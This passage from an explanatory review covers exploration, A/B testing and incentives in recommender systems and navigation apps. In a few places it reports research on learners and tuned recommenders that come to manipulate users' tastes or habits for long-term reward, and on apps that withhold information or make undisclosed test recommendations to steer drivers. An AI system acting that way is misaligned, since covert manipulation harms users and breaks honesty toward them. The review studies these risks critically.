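The same researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, moving at every step. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's rankings, no learner returns to the same copy before it is ranked. A learner that cooperates therefore lowers its own reward and raises the reward of the next learner in that copy, which is a competitor.

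In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of training without an outer loop. The main exception was a group of ten learners with an interval of one step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping also worked for Q-learning, and no run settled into cooperating most of the time.

Swapping between copies of the readership did not work for the news recommender. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far readers changed. Without that training, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies become different over time, so the best recommendations in one may be poor in another. The method also assumes that the copies do not affect each other, which would be false on a social network where users in different groups talk to one another. Other proposals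 are meant to remove the incentive from the objective itself by excluding reward that comes through chosen causal paths, such as a change in the user's tastes.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

Companies that use long A/B tests to choose between policies may be running an outer loop of this kind. This is an inference, because Krueger and colleagues tested only simulated learners. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises the similar possibility that repeated retraining and tuning might push systems trained on short-term measures towards long-term manipulation. It adds that manipulation is hard to establish on real services because nearly all popular recommenders are proprietary.

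Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, describe how Meta tunes its systems with A/B tests. A typical ranking system at a large internet company scores an item by combining several predictions about how the user will react:

score = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … 

Each f is a prediction, such as the chance that a user will comment, and each x is a weight that engineers can adjust. The engineers' tests usually compare 8 to 64 arms at once and often last weeks. In one test of a related system, the best arm on the first day was no longer best a week later.

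Every prediction in this formula could come from a model trained only on immediate reactions, while engineers choose the weights using results from weeks later. Suppose one arm of a test gives more weight to comments and therefore shows people more arguments. If some people get into the habit of coming back to argue, that arm may win the test, and engineers will make its weights the new default. The service would then be exploiting a change in its users, although no model was trained to increase their later visits. This is one reason, as Carroll and colleagues warn, it can be hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

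A long A/B test resembles the outer loop that added up reward over each interval, because an arm's result includes users' reactions to its earlier choices. In other respects, it is a much weaker outer loop. Long tests allow only two to four rounds in practice, although Meta can fit in more by running short tests alongside a long one. Tuning through A/B tests also changes only a limited number of settings, whereas population-based training copies everything the best learners have learned. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent copying to produce cooperation in their game. A few rounds of A/B tests therefore seem more likely to select for influence that an arm already happens to have on users than to build up an elaborate strategy for changing them.

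An operator could imitate context swapping by randomly reassigning users to different arms every day. No arm would then benefit much from habits it had created. But daily reassignment would also spread slow harms, like those found in Google's long ad experiments, across all the arms, making the harms much harder to notice.

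## Exploration in recommendation and the supply of content

Ordinary A/B tests can miss a policy's effects on suppliers as well as on users. Suppose one group of users gets a recommender that explores, a second group gets one that does not, and both recommenders draw on the same catalogue. The exploring recommender shows a new cooking video to a few hundred people, who like it. The other recommender learns from their reactions and starts to recommend the video too. Both groups benefit from the discovery, but only the first group is also shown the new videos that people turn out to dislike. Su and colleagues note that in such tests, exploration often appears to have no effect on engagement or to reduce it.

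### Splitting users and content together

They solved this by splitting the catalogue as well as the users. An arm with 5% of the users also gets a random 5% of the videos, and its users see only those. The two percentages match because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would spread their attention too thinly to change much. The researchers often kept all of a creator's videos in the same arm, so that success in one arm could not help the creator's videos in the other.

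They used this design for the comparison described earlier, between the platform's usual recommender and a version that reserved slots for new and little-seen videos. The system filled those slots with videos similar to ones each user had already watched. A video lost access to the slots after a set number of positive interactions. The researchers counted only the interactions that came afterwards, so a video counted as a success only if it did well without the reserved slots.

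| Positive interactions received | Period | Extra videos reaching this level in the exploring arm |
|---:|---|---:|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The increase of about 50% at the three higher levels suggests that exploration found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The gap in the seven-day counts widened as creators in the exploring arm made more videos. The researchers give no figures for this response, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from creators making more videos and how much from videos the usual recommender would have overlooked.

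These figures count successful videos, not total viewing. They could rise without any increase in total viewing if some attention moved from a few very big hits to a larger number of smaller ones.

The neural linear bandit had a much smaller effect in the same kind of experiment. The number of videos passing the 100 and 1,000 levels within seven days rose by 5.3% and 5.7%, respectively. One likely reason is that the bandit only reorders candidates nominated by earlier stages of the recommender, whereas the reserved slots had their own source of new videos.

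### Does a larger catalogue satisfy users?

Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger catalogue by hiding a random share of videos from each user in one group for four weeks. Each user had a different set of hidden videos, which stayed the same throughout. The system nominated extra candidates to replace the hidden ones, so its ranking stage had as many videos to choose from as before.

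The outcome measure was the number of people each day who had a satisfying interaction, as predicted by a model of survey answers. This number fell, and the loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos able to find an audience. The researchers infer that enlarging the catalogue would make users more satisfied, but they warn that this relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefit may level off once the catalogue is large enough.

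Another reason for caution is that hiding a random tenth of the catalogue hides about a tenth of the videos a person would have liked most, whereas adding the same number of obscure videos may not give that person anything better than what they already watch.

Another removal experiment had the opposite result. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) analysed a 2022 test on a large Asian short-video platform. For some viewers, the platform removed half of the videos by creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, who made up about 99% of all creators. These viewers watched for 0.33% longer on average. The less active viewers watched more, but the most active watched less, apparently because they valued variety.

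The two experiments removed different videos and measured different outcomes, and people who watch longer are not necessarily more satisfied. Both results could be true if most small creators' videos add little for the average viewer but a few become hits that many people would miss. Exploration would then be valuable for finding those few, and a larger catalogue would not be better in itself.

Su and colleagues have more direct evidence that exploration can satisfy users. In their six-week test of the neural linear bandit, the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily relative to the ordinary recommender, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Both groups had access to the same catalogue, so catalogue size can't explain the gain. The researchers suggest that people discovered new interests and liked seeing fresh videos.

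The researchers also tested whether exploration produces better training data. They trained one model only on logs from users whose recommender explored, and another only on logs from users whose recommender did not. They then used both models without exploration. Users who received recommendations from the first model were more satisfied, and the difference grew over three months.

There is therefore good evidence that exploration helps more videos find an audience, and that it can satisfy users in other ways. The claim that a larger catalogue increases satisfaction is still an inference from the removal test. A long experiment that split both users and content into two arms could test this directly by comparing satisfaction after the two catalogues had diverged.

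### What exploration pays creators to make

Creators may respond to exploration by changing how much they make, which topics they cover, or how much care they take. The clearest field evidence is on quantity. In a second experiment, Hu, Huang and Zhang's partner platform gave some small creators 266% more exposure than others. These creators made 5.9% more videos and gained 290% more new followers. The working paper reports that quality did not fall, while the abstract of a conference version, *Traffic Allocation Optimization on Video Sharing Platforms* (2024), reports that it rose.

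This is a small response to nearly four times the exposure. It is also little evidence of what would happen if a platform tried to promote every creator, because viewers have limited time and one creator's extra views are mostly taken from others. Splitting users and content together into arms avoids this problem, since all the creators in an arm compete for the same users' attention.

#### Subject matter

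*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) analyses how exploration affects creators' choice of subject. In the model, the recommender scores how well each creator's work matches a user's tastes and turns the scores into recommendation probabilities with the softmax formula, where a higher temperature means more exploration. Each creator tries to get as many views as possible. The researchers look for Nash equilibria, in which no creator could gain views by changing only their own work.

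Suppose half of a platform's users like football and half like cooking. A specialist's videos score 1 with one half and 0 with the other, while a generalist's videos score 0.71 with everyone. If all ten creators on the platform are generalists, each gets 10% of the views. The table shows what one of them would get by specializing in football.

| Temperature | Share of views if the creator stays general | Share if the creator specialises |
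|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 (little exploration) | 10% | 33% |
| 1 (much exploration) | 10% | 9% |

At the low temperature, the recommender sends the football videos to most of the football fans. At the high temperature, it often shows them to cooking fans and favours them only slightly when choosing videos for football fans, so the specialist would do better to go back to general videos.

Hron and colleagues prove that when the temperature is high enough, every creator making content for the average taste is at least very close to an equilibrium. In their simulations, which used tastes estimated from real film ratings and music listening, creators converged on similar content at a temperature of 1, the highest tried. At low temperatures, creators tended to spread out and defend their niches, although some versions of the model have no stable outcome and creators keep changing course. The convergence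 at high temperature is surprising because exploration is usually expected to help niche content.

The model assumes that creators are equally skilled, understand how the recommender works and can place their content exactly where they want. It also treats exploration as undirected randomness, whereas the system in Su and colleagues' experiment filled its reserved slots with new videos matched to each user's viewing history. Specialist creators could still expect to reach likely fans that way, so they should feel less pressure to make general content.

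#### Quantity and effort

In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) keep each creator's subject fixed and ask how much creators will produce. A creator's share of a user's views is proportional to

number of items × exp(β × relevance to the user)

where a lower β means more exploration. Suppose two creators compete for one type of user, with relevance 1 and 0, and each video costs a tenth of what all the views are worth. With β = 0, the recommender ignores relevance, and the creators make five videos between them in equilibrium. With β = 2, they make only about two, because the more relevant creator gets most of the views anyway and neither gains much from an extra video. But the average relevance of what users see rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

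Yao and colleagues prove that, with one type of user, more precise matching always raises immediate satisfaction but reduces production once the precision, β, is high enough. Simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators showed the same trade-off. Nothing in the model implies that maximum production is good for users. When β = 0, creators compete only on volume, and in the example half of what users see is irrelevant to them.

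Effort is the subject of Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*. Their creators regularly release new work, and the platform uses a standard learning algorithm to favour those whose earlier work did well. When the platform can observe everyone's work, a creator's effort in equilibrium is at most

[η × (1 − ε) × d/(1 − d)]^(1/(c − 1))

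Here η is the learning rate, ε is the share of recommendations made at random, d is the creator's own discount factor, and c sets how steeply costs rise with effort. Standard algorithms lower η over time, so one good video influences later recommendations less and less. With c = 2, cutting η to a tenth cuts the limit on effort to a tenth. More random exploration also lowers the limit, because careful and careless creators benefit equally from it. The researchers show that a platform can keep effort high by withholding recommendations from creators whose work falls below a set standard.

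Too little exploration can also discourage effort. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) describes new creators who expect so few early showings that they put in less effort. The platform's estimate of newcomers then falls, and the platform tests them even less. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of exposure. A guaranteed trial gives newcomers a reason to work hard if its results determine their later exposure, but views that arrive at random regardless of quality do not.

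Platforms can't easily check these predictions. Hron and colleagues point out that creators need time to adapt to a new algorithm, and that platforms cannot put creators into separate test groups without limiting who sees their work. Su and colleagues accepted that limitation to measure the effect. Hron and colleagues instead propose modelling creators' behaviour before launch to predict what a new algorithm would encourage them to make.

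### Who bears the cost

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan et al., 2018) treats exploration as a burden on present users for the benefit of future ones. A regular user may benefit later from better recommendations, but someone who tries a service once and leaves will not. The presence of one group of users can also worsen results for another. In the paper's mathematical setting, these harms between groups nearly disappear when users are varied enough for a purely exploiting system to learn from them. Operators may find it hard to check whether their users are that varied.

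Exploration may harm some users more than others even when every user gets the same amount. In Hu, Huang and Zhang's removal experiment, when the platform hid many small creators' videos, active viewers watched less but less active viewers watched more, which suggests that these videos had made the platform worse for the less active group. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, the best policy explored more with people who had broad tastes, because an unfamiliar recommendation harms them less. This would reduce the total harm but concentrate it on fewer people.

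Exploration can also reduce traffic to established creators. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) reports a live test of the same add-on that Zhu and Van Roy used for deep exploration. Little-seen videos were shown far more often, while widely seen ones lost a modest amount of traffic. Viewers finished a larger share of the videos they were shown at every level of popularity, which suggests that the recommendations did not get worse.

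A platform may also have reason to show people videos they don't want even when it has nothing to learn from doing so. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a monopoly platform funded by advertising. Even if the platform knows exactly how good each creator is, it maximizes profit by showing viewers some content that is worth less to them than the attention it takes. The extra exposure encourages creators to make better work, which attracts more viewers and lets the platform sell more advertising. Viewers are immediately worse off, although they may gain from the better content.

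In the same model, the least able creators get no views, while those just above an ability threshold get a substantial number. The platform can also pay creators money. As advertising becomes more profitable, the platform relies more on payments and makes fewer unwelcome recommendations. Slots for new creators on a real service could therefore be partly a test and partly a subsidy, and viewers could not tell the difference.

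### Growing supply and competing services

Exploration becomes harder when new content grows faster than people's viewing time. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes how, in autumn 2026, large numbers of people began making explainer videos by asking a language model to write a program that draws each frame. Zou's team used to take five days to make a five-minute science video and can now make three to five in a day. Platforms have not published how many such videos they receive.

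Zou and Xu use a simple model in which each new video must pass through trials with 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers, and 5% of new videos are good. They then add mediocre videos without increasing the total number of trial viewings. If the number of new videos triples, almost all the videos in the 2,500-viewer trials are still good. If it grows tenfold, only about 12% are good, and if it grows a hundredfold, about 0.1%. Giving every video as many trial viewers as before would not solve the problem either, because if trials originally took up 10% of viewing time, a tenfold increase in videos would make them take up all of it.

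The numbers are illustrative, and the model treats every new video alike. A system that predicts which videos have good prospects, like the Google system Wang and colleagues described, could use its trials more efficiently. Zou and Xu reply that automated screening can remove poor work but can't judge whether a competent video expresses something well. Producers can also design videos to pass the trials. When all the added videos in the model are designed this way, good ones make up only about 7% of the last group after a threefold increase in the number of videos.

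Competition between services may further reduce exploration. Suppose exploring lowers a service's clicks per user by 1% for three months and then raises them permanently to 2% above their original level. If no users leave, the service makes up the lost clicks in another month and a half. But if 3% of users switch to a rival during the first three months and never return, total clicks settle at 0.97 × 1.02, or about 99% of their original level, and the service never makes up the loss. A rival can also benefit from the discoveries without doing the exploring, because creators who find an audience on one service can post on another.

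Services compete for creators too. Zou and Xu argue that a platform can tolerate unknown creators going unseen, but not losing proven ones to a rival. When a lot of new content arrives, they expect the platform to protect established accounts and make entry harder for newcomers. They argue from industry experience and do not measure whether platforms facing more competition explore less. Competition could instead give a service a reason to explore more if exploration brings benefits quickly, as it seemed to in the six-week test of the neural linear bandit.

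### Individual and collective diversity

Recommendations can make each person's choices more varied while making the population's choices less varied. Suppose ten people each listen to a different local band. A recommender then introduces all of them to the same five famous bands, and they stop listening to the local ones. Each person now hears five bands instead of one, but the group hears five instead of ten. Researchers call this pattern the diversity paradox.

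*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of recommender in simulations based on Amazon purchases and listening records from the music service Last.fm. The recommenders ran for two simulated years and were retrained during that time. The study also varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a person picks something from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

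They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few. At the end of the Last.fm simulations, people who followed recommendations more often spread their listening more evenly. The Amazon results were weaker and varied between recommenders. Collective diversity on Amazon usually fell as people followed recommendations more often. With one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. On Last.fm, the collective changes were small, and one recommender increased both individual and collective diversity when people always followed its recommendations.

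However, when the researchers followed each simulation over time, individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate. They conclude that the apparent gain for individuals is an artifact of comparing only the final results, and that the feedback loop between people and the recommender gradually narrows what each person consumes.

The simulations do not show that recommendations cause this narrowing, because diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where people ignored the recommender completely. When simulated people chose independently, most of their options were generally popular items or ones they had already consumed, which could narrow their choices on its own.

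The measure may also exaggerate the decline. It covers only the items a person has consumed, so trying something new can lower measured diversity. Someone who has played two artists 50 times each has a Gini coefficient of 0. If that person plays a third artist once, the coefficient rises to 0.32, which counts as a loss of diversity. Counting the artists a person listens to each month would avoid this problem.

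The simulated catalogues were also fixed, with no creators who could respond to the recommender. Su and colleagues' live experiments provided some of what the simulations lacked. They measured a collective outcome, the number of successful videos, and an individual one, topics per user, which rose by 1.25%. Neither measure would show whether creators had begun to make more similar videos, as Hron and colleagues predict under heavy random exploration. To detect that, a platform would also have to compare the content of new videos over time.

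## Exploration in road navigation

A navigation app explores by sending a driver down a road it has little data on. The app needs such trips because it learns how fast a road is from the phones of drivers who take it. The driver may arrive late, whereas a viewer may lose a few minutes to a dull video when a recommender explores. Cars also slow one another down, so an app's choices affect everyone on the road, including people who have never installed it.

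### Two roads

Suppose a main road is known to take 20 minutes. A back road takes 10 minutes with probability 0.4 and 35 minutes with probability 0.6, which averages 25. The first driver the app sends there loses 5 minutes on average. If the back road is slow, later drivers stay on the main road and lose nothing. If it is fast, each of the next 100 drivers saves 10 minutes. The expected saving is 0.4 × 100 × 10 = 400 minutes, or 80 times the first driver's expected loss.

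This calculation assumes that the back road stays fast however many people use it. Suppose that all 100 drivers travel in the same hour and that each car on the back road adds 0.1 minutes to every journey there, while the main road always takes 20 minutes. If the back road is the fast kind, it takes 10 + 0.1n minutes with n cars on it. Drivers keep switching to it while it is quicker, until all 100 are on it and it also takes 20 minutes. At that point nobody saves any time, so the 5 minutes the first driver lost bring no lasting benefit.

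The drivers do best as a group if only 50 of them take the back road. Those 50 save 5 minutes each, or 250 in total, so the test has an expected benefit of 0.4 × 250 = 100 minutes. But each of the 50 drivers left on the main road could save almost 5 minutes by switching, so the app has to give them a reason to stay.

*Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* (Vasserman et al.) studies route recommendations from an app that already knows how every road responds to traffic, so it has no need to explore. On two roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, self-interested drivers can spend up to 4/3 of the lowest possible total travel time. An app that gives drivers recommendations instead of full information can lower that limit to 8/7, even though drivers are free to ignore the recommendations. The advantage shrinks as the number of roads grows.

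Traffic on the back road also harms the people who live there. Suppose they would value the combined noise, danger and waiting from each passing car at 6 minutes of a driver's time. The table shows what happens when the back road is the fast kind.

| Cars on the back road | Minutes per trip there | Minutes saved by drivers | Cost to residents | Net benefit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 12 | 160 | 120 | 40 |
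| 50 | 15 | 250 | 300 | −50 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 600 | −600 |

If the app's reward counts only travel time, 50 cars look best. If it also counts the effect on residents, the best number is 20, and the test is barely worthwhile. The test has an expected benefit of 0.4 × 40 = 16 minutes but loses 11 minutes, 5 for the first driver and 6 for the residents that driver passes.

### Why drivers explore too little

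If the main road takes 20 minutes and the back road is expected to average 25, each driver will take the main road, and nobody will find out whether the back road is fast. The University of Warwick's *the wisdom of the crowd* (2013) points out that all drivers gain from what others discover, but none wants to be sent to explore.

The problem is smaller for people who make the same trip often. A commuter who tests the back road once loses 5 minutes on average and then expects to save 4 minutes on every later trip, enough to make up the lost time within two more trips. Even so, a commuter may prefer to let somebody else test the road first. If conditions on the back road change from day to day, a commuter can learn little about today's conditions from yesterday's test.

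An app could send some drivers down the back road without telling them why, but it may lose their trust if they notice. In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) ask how much exploration an app can get from drivers who understand exactly how it works and follow its advice only when that is in their own interest. In their model, people arrive one at a time, know their place in the queue, and choose once between two options. Each option's value is fixed but unknown at first, and only the app sees how earlier choices turned out.

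The app's advantage is that it can withhold some results from drivers. For example, suppose drivers no longer know how long the main road takes. It is equally likely to take 13, 20 or 30 minutes, an average of 21, and the assumptions about the back road stay the same.

1. Driver 1 takes the main road because it has the better average, and the app learns how long it takes.
2. If the app published that time, driver 2 would try the back road only if the main road took 30 minutes, which has a probability of one third. Instead, the app keeps the time secret and recommends the back road if the main road took either 20 or 30. Driver 2 can work out that, given this recommendation, the main road averages 25 minutes, the same as the back road. Driver 2 therefore has no reason to refuse, and the probability of a test doubles to two thirds.
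3. The app recommends the back road to driver 3 if driver 2 has tested it and found that it takes 10 minutes, or if the main road takes 13 minutes and nobody has tested the back road yet. The chance that driver 2 has found a fast back road is about 27%, and following the advice then saves 15 minutes on average. The chance that driver 3 is the tester is 33%, and following the advice then costs 12 minutes on average. The expected gain and loss are both 4 minutes, so driver 3 also has no reason to refuse.
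4. From driver 4 onwards, the app knows both times and sends everyone down the faster road.

Driver 3 follows the recommendation despite the risk of being a tester, because it might instead be based on what driver 2 discovered. As the app learns more, its advice becomes more valuable, and it can include more tests without drivers being able to tell which recommendations are tests. When the main road takes only 13 minutes, testing the back road adds an average of 12 minutes to the tester's trip and saves each later driver an expected 1.2 minutes. The test is therefore worthwhile only if more than ten drivers are still to come.

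Kremer and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind is the best the app can do. The number of drivers who have to take the worse road stays below a fixed limit, so the average loss per driver shrinks towards zero as the total number of drivers grows.

The method works only if the app might have bad news about the main road. In the original example, everyone knows that the main road takes 20 minutes, so no message about it can make the back road's average of 25 minutes look attractive. Kremer and colleagues point out this limit, but they also show that the app can achieve the ideal result if drivers have no idea of their place in the queue. With 101 drivers in the original example, the app recommends the back road to one tester and, 40% of the time, to the other 100 as well. On average, it makes 41 recommendations, which save a total of 395 minutes after subtracting the tester's loss. A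 driver who receives one can therefore expect to save more than 9 minutes by following it.

Real drivers usually know something about their place in the order of drivers, such as whether they are setting out before or after the rush hour. The app can come closer to the ideal when drivers know their place less precisely.

### When conditions keep changing

In that model, a single trip reveals a road's travel time for good, and drivers do not slow each other down. Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, drop both assumptions. At most one driver sets out in each short period, with probability λ, and chooses between a safe road and one or more risky ones. Each road's travel time then changes according to the rule

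next travel time = c × current travel time + Δ if the driver took this road

where c measures how much of the existing traffic remains and Δ is the delay that one more car causes. The safe road has a fixed c below 1, so it clears steadily. On a risky road, c switches at random between a low value, when the road is clearing quickly, and a high value of 1 or more, when an accident or ice keeps it jammed.

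The app can't observe c directly, so it relies on drivers' hazard reports, which are sometimes wrong. In one of Li and Duan's illustrations, c is 0.2 in good conditions and 1.2 in bad ones, Δ is 2 minutes, and drivers report a hazard 80% of the time in bad conditions and 30% of the time in good ones. Suppose a risky road takes 10 minutes and the app estimates a 50% chance that it is in bad condition. If a driver takes the road and reports a hazard, that chance rises to 73%, and the next driver's expected travel time is 11.3 minutes. If the driver reports no hazard, the chance falls to 22% and the expected time to 6.2 minutes. Each trip therefore gives later drivers useful information but also slows them by adding traffic.

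Li and Duan compare myopic routing with socially optimal routing. Myopic routing assigns each driver the road with the shortest expected travel time at that moment. Socially optimal routing minimises the total travel time of present and future drivers, discounting later trips by a factor ρ, which plays the same role as γ elsewhere.

Myopic routing explores too little when a risky road is probably in bad condition, because no driver wants to check whether it has cleared. It explores too much when the road is probably in good condition, because drivers crowd onto it without considering the delay they cause to those behind them. It would be better to send some of them along the safe road and let the risky one clear. In the illustration, myopic routing switches from exploring too much to exploring too little when the chance of bad conditions rises above 45%.

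To measure the damage, Li and Duan use the price of anarchy, the largest possible ratio between the total cost of myopic routing and the lowest achievable cost. They prove that it is at least

1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ))

With ρ = 0.9, this is 10 if a driver arrives in every period (λ = 1) and 5.3 if drivers arrive in only half of the periods.

When λ = 1, the formula is the same as the one for the effective horizon, and the extreme case behind it shows why. The safe road and the risky road look equally slow, so nobody tries the risky one, and every driver spends the full travel time in every period. A single trip on the risky road would have revealed that it was clearing, and later trips on it would have taken almost no time. Drivers therefore spend the full travel time about ten times under myopic routing and about once under optimal routing.

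Few real roads offer savings like that. In the two-road example without congestion, myopic routing takes 20 minutes per driver. Testing the back road takes the first driver 25 minutes on average and lowers the average for later drivers to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16. With one driver per period and ρ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 200 minutes for myopic routing and 169 with the test, a ratio of 1.18. Even without discounting, the ratio could not exceed 20/16 = 1.25. The lower bound of 10 shows how badly myopic routing can do in principle, but it is little guide to how much time drivers lose in an ordinary city.

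#### Hiding and revealing traffic information

Li and Duan propose that the app always recommend the socially optimal road but usually keep current travel times to itself. Drivers without this information fall back on what they know about each road's long-run condition. If that would lead someone onto a risky road when the safe one is better for everybody, the app reveals the current times, so that the driver can see if the risky road is badly jammed. Otherwise it hides them. This policy limits the price of anarchy to

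1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)/2)

which is never more than 2, and is 1.8 for λ = 1 and ρ = 0.9. Hiding everything from everyone would be much worse. Drivers would keep choosing a road with a good long-run record even on a day when it was at a standstill, and the ratio could grow without limit.

The guarantee weakens if drivers can look up the hidden information elsewhere. Li and Duan calculate that if only 10% of drivers rely on a single app, the limit rises to 5.3 at the same settings. Withholding travel times would also give drivers a reason to install a competitor's app.

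For a more realistic test, the researchers used Baidu traffic data from weekend peak hours in Shanghai. They took readings every two minutes for three hours along routes from the main railway station to Shanghai Tower, fitted their model to the data and simulated drivers on it. Myopic routing cost more than twice the optimum, and hiding all information cost more than 2.8 times the optimum. The proposed policy stayed within 20% of the optimum. These results depend on the model's rule for how traffic builds up. The simulation also let at most one driver set out every two minutes, far fewer than in a city's rush hour.

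Two related papers make different assumptions about the drivers. In *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (2024), many drivers set out at once, and the travel cost under myopic routing can be more than twice the optimum. Li and Duan hide all information from one group of drivers and give the other group partly random recommendations. This keeps the cost below 5/4 of the optimum, and they prove that no other policy based only on information can guarantee better. *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (2024) considers commuters who remember their earlier trips and can use them to see through the app's advice. Publishing everything and hiding everything can both be arbitrarily bad in this setting, so the researchers vary the recommendations according to what each driver has already seen.

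All three papers assume that Google Maps and Waze route people myopically, but there is some evidence against this. According to Kremer and colleagues, Waze's president and co-founder said publicly that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. They add that Waze has to limit how often it does this to avoid losing users. The remark doesn't show how much the app explored, and it is more than a decade old. But it means that Li and Duan's figures compare their proposals with a hypothetical myopic app, and may overstate how much a real app would gain from them.

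### Learning how a road responds to traffic

Even if an app knows how long a road takes today, it may not know how long it would take with twice as many cars. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning for Traffic Navigation in Congested Networks*, give an algorithm that learns this while it routes people. It assumes that the average travel time on each stretch of road rises in a straight line with the number of cars, and it works in a repeated cycle:

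1. The app collects travel times from the latest trips and updates its estimates of each road's line.
2. It keeps a range of plausible values around each estimate, which is wide for roads with little data.
3. It plans the next set of routes as if every road were as fast as its range allows.

This is an upper-confidence-bound method that minimizes travel time instead of maximizing reward, so it uses an optimistic estimate of the travel time on a little-used road until enough drivers have tried it.

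Gollapudi and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to the number of road segments and to √T × log T, where T is the number of steps. The limit on regret per step therefore falls to about a fifth when T grows from 100 to 10,000. The limit also falls as the number of travellers rises, since a busy app collects more data at each step. The platform can aim to minimise either total travel time or the travel time of each self-interested user. The researchers also tried the algorithm on New York City's road network.

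The straight-line assumption matters because it lets the app predict travel times in heavy traffic from those it has seen in light traffic. *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games* (2020) shows what can go wrong without it. The paper constructs a network containing a road that behaves identically in two possible worlds as long as traffic stays below a certain level. Above that level, travel times rise slowly in one world and steeply in the other. When drivers choose their own routes, traffic on this road never reaches that level, however many people are travelling in total, so they use the road all the time without learning which world they are in. The second world is a decoy in the sense that Slivkins and colleagues use, and an app could rule it out only by sending many drivers down the road together, rather than one at a time.

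### Google's ten-city experiment

The largest public test of an app's power over traffic involved directing many drivers at once. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment that Google ran with Google Maps in ten large US cities and published in *Nature Cities*. In each city, the researchers used past traffic patterns to select about 100 congested stretches of road. They then made the routing software penalize those stretches more heavily, so that it favored alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road.

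The experiment alternated daily between the new routing and the ordinary routing across a whole city for six months. On its days, the new routing applied to every trip that would have used one of the selected stretches. The experiment changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of the trips that Google observed.

Even so, traffic moved measurably faster:

- **Selected stretches:** speeds rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by between 0.5% and 1%.
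- **All affected roads:** speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. This group includes the roads that received the diverted traffic.

These are median estimates across cities, and the gain varied between them. A speed increase of 0.35% saves about six seconds on a 30-minute drive. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes the news site SFGate, which reported that speeds rose by about 4.6% in the targeted areas of cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers had selected highways.

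The experiment confirms on real streets that moving a small number of cars off a crowded road can help the rest, as the two-road example suggests. But engineers fixed the policy in advance, including the roads and the size of the change, and the routing software did not learn from the results. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about what a self-learning router would discover, or whether it would find ways to raise its reward that nobody wanted.

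The published figures also do not show how the diverted drivers fared. Arora and Kreidieh describe the alternatives as similar in travel time, but they report speeds by road rather than by group of drivers. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the diverted drivers or the city authorities.

### What alternating days can show

An ordinary A/B test would have given the wrong result here. Suppose every driver uses a highway that takes 30 minutes. An app diverts a tenth of them to another road that takes 29 minutes, and with fewer cars the highway now takes 28. Every trip is shorter, but the test would show the diverted drivers taking a minute longer than the others, because the drivers still on the highway also benefit from the diversion.

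Su and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving each group of users its own share of the catalogue. Drivers in a city can't be separated this way because they share the same roads, so Google's researchers compared the same city on different days. This method, called a switchback or crossover design, captures effects on all road users, including people without the app, as long as those effects appear and fade within a day.

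Comparing alternating days can miss slower effects. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, told SFGate that faster roads may attract more drivers, an effect known as induced demand. Suppose new routing immediately makes a road 2% faster, but extra traffic would eventually cancel the whole gain if the routing were permanent. When the routing is used only every other day, the average gain is only 1%. Drivers can't easily tell the two kinds of day apart, so the extra traffic appears on both and slows the road by about 1%, and the comparison still shows a gain of about 2%.

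| | Immediate effect | Extra traffic | Change from original speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Days with new routing | +2% | −1% | +1% |
| Days with ordinary routing | 0% | −1% | −1% |
| Measured difference | | | 2% |
| New routing every day | +2% | −2% | 0% |

The experiment would show a gain of 2% for a policy with no lasting effect. Running it for six years instead of six months would not help, because the new routing would still never last more than a day at a time. For environments with a memory, Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed holding each choice for longer than the memory lasts. Driving habits last much longer than a day, so each routing policy would have to stay in place for much longer too.

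Habits can also bias the result in the other direction. If some drivers find a pleasant alternative on a day with the new routing and use it again the next day, the ordinary days improve too. If a quarter of a 2% gain carried over in this way, the measured difference would be only 1.5%.

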